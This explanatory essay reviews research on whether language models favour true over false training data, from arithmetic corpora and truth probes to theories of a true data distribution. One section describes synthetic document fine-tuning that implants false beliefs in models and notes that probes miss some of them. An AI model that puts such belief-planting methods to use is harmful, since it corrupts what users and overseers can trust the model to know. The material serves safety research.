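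Krestnikov withdraws the claim about description length and two others from the first version. One was that preference falls below chance for coherent errors, which turned out to be an effect of solution length. The other was that the preference against random errors exists at every model size. Krestnikov also no longer claims that this preference persists when only a tenth of the solutions are correct, because only pair accuracy was available for that case.

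The result for the rule with a single stored constant still doesn't fit. That rule is as consistent as a false rule can be, yet the correct answer's share was above 50 percent at every model size, from 62.6 percent in the smallest models to 55.6 percent in the largest. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule make the difference. Until that is known, these experiments don't support the claim that models never filter out a consistent false rule.

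### Falsehood that a model can predict

Predictability might explain the results if description length doesn't. To test this, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers the same and changed only the rule for choosing among them. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten, and a digit in the problem determined which number to add. For example, if the last digit of the first factor determines the number and the table's entry for 3 is 6, the wrong answer to 23 × 47 is always 1,087 instead of 1,081. A network can learn this rule, which Krestnikov calls the *selector*.

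Other corpora used harder selectors. Two added up two or three digits to find the place in the table. Another used all the numbers in the problem, and the networks never learned it. The networks had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but Krestnikov tested some of the harder selectors only at the smaller sizes. The table gives the range of the correct answer's share across the sizes tested.

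| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Correct answer's share (percent) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5 to 56.8 |
| By a fixed rule the networks never learned | 53.2 to 56.1 |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6 to 49.2 |
| By one digit | 43.1 to 44.7 |
| By one coherent false rule | 49.3 to 50.7 |

The second row shows why description length was the wrong quantity. That selector is a short, fixed rule, so an ideal compressor would find it, but these networks could predict its output no better than random errors, much as the networks of Finzi and colleagues could predict rule 30 no better than coin tosses. A preference for truth appeared only when the networks couldn't predict the falsehood, whether or not it had a simple cause.

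The share below 50 percent for the one-digit selector doesn't show that the networks favored the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the selector picked, by about 65 to 35. Combining the averages suggests that the correct answer holds roughly 43 percent of the probability, the selected wrong answer 24 percent, and the other wrong answers about a third. A network that had fully learned the selector would give the other wrong answers no probability. The networks trained on this corpus may just have predicted the correct product less confidently, and Krestnikov says the saved results cannot rule that out. The corpora also contained different problems, so the networks may not have learned multiplication equally well.

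False rules can also be predictable without being logically consistent. In another test, the false rules made every sum one too large and every difference two too small. Adding 3 to 5 then gives 9, but taking 3 away from 9 gives 4, so subtraction no longer undoes addition. Pair accuracy was still at chance, 49.0 percent, in the smallest models. Each problem here has only one wrong answer, so pair accuracy isn't inflated. For next-token prediction, it may be enough that the rules are easy to predict one line at a time.

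### Replacing the names in Wikipedia

To test whether the results hold for ordinary text, Krestnikov replaced the names of people, places and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each name had the same replacement throughout the corpus. Pair accuracy was between 45.9 and 48.7 percent, so the models showed no preference for the original names. These false paragraphs averaged 28 characters longer than the true ones, and nearly all the pairs differed in length, so length could have had a small effect on the result.

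It is unsurprising that the models did no better, because a corpus that always writes "Lyon" for "Paris" keeps nearly every relation between words and changes only the labels, as the record-keeper did by swapping "gull" and "owl". The test shows that models accept a consistent renaming, which is a weaker result than showing that they accept a false theory of how cities or people behave.

In the random version, where replacements varied, pair accuracy was about 70 percent, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it. Half the paragraphs had eight or more replaced names. With only ten possible replacements for each, eight names would allow 100 million false versions of a paragraph, so a model that copied frequencies would get nearly every comparison right. Paragraphs with a single name have fewer false versions, about 2,800 on average, but even then a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave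 the true name only 5.6 percent of the total probability. Many names are plausible in a typical sentence, and their combined probability far exceeds that of the true name.

This is a single-author preprint about small models, and its main measure works only where someone can list every possible falsehood. Results from the two mathematical corpora agree on the preference against random errors only at 86 million parameters. The runs above a billion parameters used two random seeds per condition and less than half a pass through the training text. A GPT-2 network with 413 million parameters showed hardly any preference against random errors (51.2 percent), so the effect may depend on the architecture. Compression is also still an interpretation, because the experiments don't measure how compactly a network stores each system of rules. After Krestnikov's own corrections, the remaining finding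 is that models mostly didn't filter out falsehoods they could predict.

### False statements that occur together

Real documents usually make more than one claim, which gives a model another way to tell true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. A page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than other pages to later say that the earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

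Earlier studies had found that a linear probe can separate true from false statements in many language models, and that the probe's direction works across different subjects. To see how such a direction could arise, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on artificial sequences of four tokens. Each sequence contained a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Both attributes were correct in 99 percent of the sequences and random in the rest.

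Knowing whether a sequence is true or false helps the network predict the second attribute. If there are very many possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the prediction loss by the entropy of a coin that lands heads as often as sequences are true. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The networks still learned the distinction in the 99 percent case, but slowly. They memorised the correct attribute of every subject within about 1,000 training batches, while a direction separating true from false sequences appeared only after about 7,500. These networks didn't develop the direction when every sequence was true.

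The mechanism is simple enough to follow:

1. The network learns to store an attribute for each subject.
2. When it reads a subject and its attribute, it combines the vectors for the two. If the attribute matches the stored one, they largely cancel. Otherwise they leave a longer vector.
3. A *normalisation* step rescales every vector to the same length. This magnifies whatever else the vector contains, and the effect is greater after a match, because less of the vector comes from the first pair.
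4. The network's prediction of the second attribute is therefore confident after a true statement and hesitant after a false one.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained somewhat larger transformers on simple English statements, pairing true with true and false with false. They also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. When two false statements preceded a question instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the model's internal vectors along the direction from false to true tended to raise that probability, even after false statements.

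In this work, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. The false attributes were random, so the true one was also the only consistent one. A network would develop the same direction if the most frequent attribute were a popular myth. The false sequences could instead have always paired a subject with the same wrong attribute, as with Krestnikov's coherent errors. If both sets of attributes were then equally common, a network could learn to tell the sets apart but could not learn which was true, as with Joshi and colleagues' equations.

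It is also unclear how strongly falsehoods occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1 percent of the events labelled with certainty were "certain-false", and finding one such event in an article raised the probability that another event from it was also certain-false to about 4 percent. But labels of this kind usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a concert didn't take place would count as certain-false. The clustering may therefore have more to do with reports of cancelled or failed plans than with unreliable articles.

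### Consistency as a test for truth

If a model represents truth internally, researchers might be able to find out what it knows without having to trust what it writes. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this called *contrast-consistent search*, which needs no correct answers. It starts from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's internal vectors and outputs a probability *p⁺* for the first version and *p⁻* for the second. Training minimises

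(*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*))² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving both probabilities near 0.5. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a model other than its representation of what is true would satisfy both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reduce both terms of its training loss to zero using any feature that divides questions into two groups. Suppose a probe gives the "yes" version of a question a probability of 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and does the reverse for the "no" version. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms are zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend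 on which answer is correct.

The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They took film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many probes learned to detect which word had been added, some with perfect accuracy, instead of whether the review was positive. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes detected Alice's opinion. In a third test, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. On texts about companies, the outputs of almost half the probes then matched Alice's wrong answers, though these probes did well on all other topics.

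Consistency seemed to contribute little even when the method worked. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and ignores consistency, gave similar answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to Locatello and colleagues' theorem about hidden factors, where many solutions also fit equally well.

A stricter consistency test might exclude features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated character. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs are mostly consistent, so they would pass the stricter test too. Farquhar and colleagues note that their probes might have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not what Alice believed. But Andreas's encyclopedia, in which each type of author had a mostly coherent set of beliefs,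 shows why the problem would remain with better probes.

### Training on coherent false documents

More recent experiments have tried to replace facts that models had already learned with false ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. In this method, one language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assume a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350, and another model is trained on them. In most experiments they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents about one claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

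Repeating a claim when asked is weak evidence that a model has absorbed it, so the researchers also tested whether the model used the claim elsewhere. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. For most of the 24 claims, the trained models continued to apply and defend the false claim. Models given the claim only in a prompt also applied it, but often abandoned it when challenged. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test with another model, Qwen3-32B.

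After training, probes that could tell true statements from false ones in general knowledge also usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe by training a smaller model on 20 false and 20 true claims and searching for any direction that separated them. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. A linear probe may therefore be unable to distinguish some falsehoods from knowledge. Detecting a claim doesn't show that the model represents it as false, because the probe may have picked up other differences, such as the synthetic documents' frequent expressions of surprise.

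The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the same law. The false documents agreed with one another in every case, so their agreement alone wasn't enough to make the model fully accept a claim. This is possibly because much of the model's earlier training text is connected to the inverse-square law, while little of it depends on whether a golfer turned down an offer in 2022.

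Other studies suggest that the amount and setting of training matter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents for each of five false claims, including the one about cakes. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the claims' traces in the models' internal vectors, but also affected how far the models accepted the claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on 200 to 500 documents per claim, with the claim stated in the prompt. This produced firmer belief than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the claims more easily when challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents about one claim.

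### Separating frequency from consistency

In most of these experiments, the more consistent answer is also more common. The true attributes in Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences have both properties, so the results can't show which matters more. The false documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments agree with one another, but there are also thousands of them, and the model is trained on them last. Their success could be due to repetition or recency as much as to consistency. Farquhar and colleagues studied probes on trained models, so their results show how consistency can mislead an observer, not how it affects training.

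Krestnikov's corpora come closest to separating the effect of frequency from that of error structure, because some runs change the structure of the errors while holding frequency fixed, and others do the reverse. When a coherent false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the smallest models gave its answer the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs, rising to 90 percent of pairs when it supplied 80 percent. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so this result doesn't come from errors being split among several answers. Once both the correct and false rules were predictable, the models largely followed the more common one.

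A coherent falsehood might still be at a disadvantage if it conflicts with something else the model has to predict. Krestnikov tested this by taking problems with coherent errors and adding steps that check the results. If a false rule makes 6 × 7 equal 36, dividing 36 by 7 exposes the mistake. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2 to 70.9 percent in the smallest models and from 51.4 to 60.5 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov didn't measure the correct answer's share of the total probability in this experiment, so part of the rise could again come from splitting. But the rise is consistent with the failure to implant the false law of gravity firmly. In both cases, the falsehood conflicted with other text that depended on the truth, as well as with the true answer to the same question.

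## Is there a true data-generating distribution at all?

Krestnikov knew how often each answer appeared in his corpora because he generated them with a program he controlled. Most data do not come from such a program, and theorists assume the "true distribution" in their theorems about learning. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that no such distribution exists, and that assuming one is most misleading when the data are about people. If they are right, even the weak form of the assumption fails.

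### Three borrowers

If the true distribution is defined as the frequencies in a whole population, it depends on which population we choose. Höltgen and Williamson consider predicting whether a person in the UK with certain attributes will commit a crime within a year. A data set of a few thousand people could count as a sample from everyone in the country over 10 years, or over 20. These populations have different distributions, and the data don't determine which is the true one. If the data record many attributes, very few people share any one combination, so its frequency can differ a lot between the two periods.

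Their other example is a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. Suppose that, among millions of records, only three match a favourable profile with a very high income, and two of those three borrowers happened to default. The population's default rate for this profile is 2/3, but it would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant for that reason, since one more borrower who repaid would lower the rate to 1/2. A good model instead follows the general trend that people with higher incomes default less, so it isn't meant to match the exact distribution of the population.

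The probability that such a borrower defaults depends on which attributes the bank records. This is a problem for anyone who defends a true distribution by calling 2/3 a poor estimate of the real probability. Similarly, a person's risk of lung cancer differs depending on whether we group them with everyone their age or only with smokers their age. With enough attributes, the group shrinks to one person, who either gets the disease or doesn't. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Höltgen and Williamson add that quantum mechanics doesn't solve it. Even if the world is fundamentally random, the quantum probability that a coin lands heads could vary from toss to toss with tiny differences in conditions, and nobody could calculate it.

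This argument works better against a single true distribution than against facts about frequencies, because the frequencies are facts once someone has fixed the population, the period and the attributes. But without a true distribution, predictions about individuals have no common standard to be judged against. Höltgen and Williamson cite a study by Watson-Daniels and colleagues on predicting credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis, in which models with nearly the same, near-optimal loss often gave the same person probabilities 20 to 40 percentage points apart. If each person had a true probability, at most one of two models that disagreed about a person could be right.

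Höltgen and Williamson concede that a true distribution can be a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudorandom number generators. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, they explain that the probabilities in games of chance look objective because further information hardly changes them. Even this stability depends on what the observer can find out. Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat casinos at roulette with hand-made devices, and anyone with the key to a pseudorandom generator can predict every bit.

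### Learning from a finite population

Höltgen and Williamson argue that counting can explain how models predict anything if there is no true distribution. Suppose 20 of 100 loans end in default. Of all the ways to divide the loans into two halves of 50, about 98 percent put between 6 and 14 defaults in each half. So one half is usually a good guide to the other, and this conclusion doesn't assume any probabilities.

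They extend this to learning by adapting a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik. Take a population of *l* + *k* records, each labelled yes or no, and draw *l* of them for training, leaving at least as many. The learner chooses from a set of rules with *VC dimension* *h*, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Then the share of draws in which any rule's error rate on the remaining records differs from its error rate on the training records by more than *ε* is less than

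9 × (2*l*)ʰ/*h*! × e^(−*ε*²*l*/4),

provided *l* is greater than 2/*ε*. With a VC dimension of 3, 20,000 training records and an *ε* of 0.1, this is less than one draw in 50 million. With 10,000 training records, the formula gives a number above 1 and is useless.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a rule does worse on the remaining records than on the training records by more than *ε*. In at least half of the ways to draw a test set of *l* records from the remainder, it also does worse on the test set by more than *ε*/2.
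2. It is therefore enough to count the ways of dividing 2*l* records into two halves on which some rule's error rates differ by more than *ε*/2. For any one rule these divisions are rare, as with the loans.
3. There may be infinitely many rules, but the VC dimension limits the number of different ways they can label 2*l* records. Adding up the rare divisions for all these labellings gives the bound.

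The theorem counts possible draws, but a bank has only one, and it isn't random because the training records come from the past and the remaining records from the future. If lending conditions change in between, this draw may well be one of the rare bad ones. Höltgen and Williamson note that their count would become a probability if every draw were equally likely, but that would be an extra assumption.

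Their approach does make the selection of records easier to describe. They use a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in which the gap between a sample's average and the population's average is

*ρ* × *σ* × √((*N* − *l*)/*l*).

Here *N* is the size of the population, *l* the size of the sample, *σ* the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and *ρ* the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. The newspaper that reported every fire but few quiet nights covered 69 of 1,000 nights. The correlation between fires and coverage was 0.52, so the gap is 0.52 × 0.14 × 3.67 = 0.27. This matches the difference between the share of nights with fires in the newspaper, 29 percent, and in the town, 2 percent. The calculation requires the population and the sample, but not a distribution that generated them.

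### Compression without a true distribution

Rissanen, the main originator of MDL, rejected the idea that data "actually were generated by a distribution of some kind". According to Grünwald, Rissanen saw a model as a language for describing useful properties of data. For example, if a quarter of the bits in a string are 1s, that is a correct summary of the string no matter what produced it.

Rissanen also redefines "noise", which usually means randomness in the source, as the number of bits still needed after the model has described what it can. The first million digits of π are all noise relative to a model that treats them as independent random digits, which needs 3.3 million bits to encode them, but they contain no noise relative to a program that computes π.

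This view lets statisticians use models that are plainly false, such as the simple models that work well in spam filters. It also answers the complaint that simple models cannot be true of a complex world. Grünwald says preferring simple models for small samples is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

However, someone who holds this view cannot also say that compression brings a model closer to the truth. In the code-length identity, "closer" meant a smaller KL divergence from *p*, the true distribution. Without *p*, that divergence is undefined, and we can say only that one description of the data is, for example, 300 bits shorter than another. To restore the claim, one would have to assume that the data have a source the candidate models can approximate, which Rissanen refused to do. A short description can still state truths about the data it describes, but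 this doesn't show that the next data will have the same regularities or that the data are accurate.

### Beliefs that ignore the order

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to use distributions without believing in them. A person's beliefs about a series of observations are *exchangeable* if rearranging the observations never changes their probability. For yes-or-no observations, only the number of each then matters. De Finetti's *representation theorem* states that if beliefs about an infinite series are exchangeable, the probability of any particular sequence of *n* observations with *k* yeses is

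the average of *θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over some distribution of *θ*.

Someone who thought that a coin with an unknown, fixed bias *θ* had produced the data would reason in exactly this way. For other kinds of observation, a whole unknown distribution replaces *θ*. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) describes learning from exchangeable data as equivalent to assigning a prior to that distribution.

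The coin need not exist. According to *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021), the theorem lets an agent act as if there were unknown parameters while treating them only as part of its beliefs. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) similarly argues that exchangeability concerns how people use information, not the mechanism behind the data. It warns that the usual wording, in which observations come from a random distribution *F*, may misleadingly suggest that a true *F* exists.

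Suppose a loan officer thinks the order of the borrowers is irrelevant and initially considers every default rate equally likely. After two of the three borrowers default, she gives the next one a (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60 percent chance of defaulting. A colleague who initially expected a rate of 5 percent, as firmly as if he had already seen one default in 20 loans, gives a (2 + 1)/(3 + 20) = 13 percent chance. On this view, neither has to be mistaken about a true probability. After 2,000 defaults in 3,000 loans, they would say 66.7 and 66.3 percent. They come to agree because both ignore the order and neither ruled out the observed rate in advance.

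Ignoring the order of the data is itself a judgement, and can be a bad one. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains that de Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement, not a requirement of rationality. Someone who suspects that a thermometer's scale has slipped should care about the order of its readings. De Finetti also studied *partial exchangeability*, which suits data of several kinds. If the shepherd and the postmistress had signed their slips, a reader could ignore the order of each writer's slips without treating the two writers' slips as interchangeable. A similar theorem then applies, with an unknown rate for each writer.

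*Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses de Finetti's original theorem to connect next-token prediction with inference about a hidden process that generates the text. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real text, because word order matters there, but it may be a reasonable approximation when inferring something like a document's topic.

The theorem also requires an infinite sequence of observations, and *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) notes that it does not hold in general for finite ones. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one red and one black. Red then black is as likely as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. But two flips of a coin, even one picked at random from a mixture of coins, match at least half the time, and these two draws never match. So exchangeability doesn't quite restore a fixed distribution for Höltgen and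 Williamson's finite populations, although with millions of records the difference is small.

### Forecasts for any sequence

*Prediction of individual sequences* requires no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. The learner starts with a pool of forecasters and gives them weights that add up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so they again add up to 1.

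Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the guarantee that, on every possible sequence, the learner's code is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits longer than the code of a forecaster with initial weight *w*. The proof starts like the proof of Solomonoff's bound, with a forecaster in place of a program, but stops before averaging over data from a supposed source.

Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 90 percent chance every day and another gives it 10 percent, and a learner combines their forecasts, starting with equal weights. It rains on three of four days. Coding the weather takes 3.8 bits with the first forecaster's probabilities, 10.1 with the second's and 4.8 with the learner's, which is within 1 bit of the better forecaster. With 1,024 forecasters of equal starting weight, the learner needs at most 10 bits more than the best of them, even if an opponent chooses every outcome to make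 the learner fail.

This guarantee is only relative to the pool, so if every forecaster in it is poor, the learner can be just as poor. It also does not ensure that the learner's forecasts will converge to the right ones whenever some forecaster's do. Because the guarantee concerns code length, the learner may be less accurate than an overconfident forecaster in its pool. Like Solomonoff's bound, the guarantee applies to predicting the records, whether or not they are true.

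Enlarging the pool cannot remove the first problem for any learner a computer can run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963. Suppose each outcome is chosen to be one to which the learner's forecast gives a probability of 50 percent or less. The learner then needs at least 1 bit per outcome, or a million bits after a million steps. Another program could compute the same forecasts, choose the outcomes in the same way, and so predict each one with certainty, using no bits. So no computable learner can do nearly as well as every computable forecaster.

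### No free lunch

*No-free-lunch theorems* extend this kind of limit to other learning problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. Three mornings have eight possible histories. A learning algorithm guesses each morning's result from the previous ones, and there are 128 such algorithms. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. If all histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, including one that always expects the opposite of the day before.

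David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. By de Finetti's theorem, these exchangeable probabilities are the beliefs of someone certain that the oatmeal works like a fair coin. Even a thousand tasty mornings in a row would leave that person's next forecast at 50 percent. If instead every rate of tasty mornings is equally likely at first, two tasty mornings raise the forecast for the third to 75 percent. Under this assumption, guessing the same as the day before is wrong 39 percent of the time over three mornings, and guessing the opposite is wrong 61 percent (both start with a blind guess on the first morning).

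Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on how likely the histories are. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. They argue that many standard methods also take as input a set of hypotheses that someone has chosen for the problem. We can then justify such a method relative to that choice by proving that it performs about as well as the set allows.

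These theorems are good evidence that learning requires assumptions, but they don't show that we have to assume a true distribution exists. A bank could instead assume that future borrowers will resemble past ones, or that at least one forecaster in its pool is good.

### What Solomonoff's theory assumes

Solomonoff's predictor seems to avoid choosing a set of hypotheses, since it includes every program and favours the short ones. Its error bound can look like a proof that preferring simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, set out this argument in order to criticise it:

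1. Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, in the sense of short programs.
2. These predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

"Essentially every case" means every case in which the source is computable. (The precise condition is slightly weaker, that a program can approximate the source's probabilities from below.) Sterkenburg then applied a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. It states that the Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal programming language, are exactly the predictors that average over all sources that meet this condition, using weights that a program can approximate. Favouring short programs and assuming a computable source are therefore two descriptions of the same method. Sterkenburg wrote that "We got out what we put in", since the argument amounts to saying that predictors that assume a computable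 source are reliable when the source is computable.

The preference for short programs isn't needed for reliability. Any weighted average of sources has the same kind of bound on its expected excess, log₂(1/*w*) bits for a source with weight *w*, however the weights are chosen. If a program a million bits long had half the total weight, the expected excess on data from that program would be at most 1 bit. Any finite sequence can also have a short program in some language, since we are free to choose the language.

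The bound still holds under this criticism, but it is no longer evidence that short descriptions are more likely to be true. The criticism also weakens the comparison of language models with Solomonoff induction. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor, good or bad, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of language and computing limits.

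In 2016, Sterkenburg saw more promise in treating computability as a limit on the methods people can design than as a fact about the world. Solomonoff's predictor would then do about as well as any method they could design. The later chapter is more pessimistic because the predictor's forecasts are not computable, or even approximable from below, so the predictor is not one of those methods.

### Prediction is easier to rescue than truth

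The most practical defence of a true distribution is that it is a useful idealisation. Höltgen and Williamson largely accept this, as they want to show where the concept misleads, not to abolish it. Its usefulness depends on how stable the data are. Researchers can check this by fitting a model to one year's text and measuring its code length on the next year's. If the data are stable enough, the idealisation justifies prediction. De Finetti's theorem and the pool of forecasters also justify prediction, without requiring the distribution to be real.

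None of these replies justifies the claim about truth. If the distribution is only a convenient fiction, a model that gets closer to it isn't getting closer to the truth. No-free-lunch theorems show that a learner has to assume something, but not that any particular assumption is true. Someone who says that compression reveals the mechanism needs evidence other than code length that the mechanism exists, that the data identify it and that the records are accurate. For planetary orbits, physics supplies much of that evidence.

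Even Höltgen and Williamson could accept one true distribution for language models. When a developer uses a random-number generator to draw training documents from a fixed collection, the sampling procedure gives each document a definite probability. A model can get closer to this distribution by compressing better, but the distribution is over a collection of documents that the developer chose.
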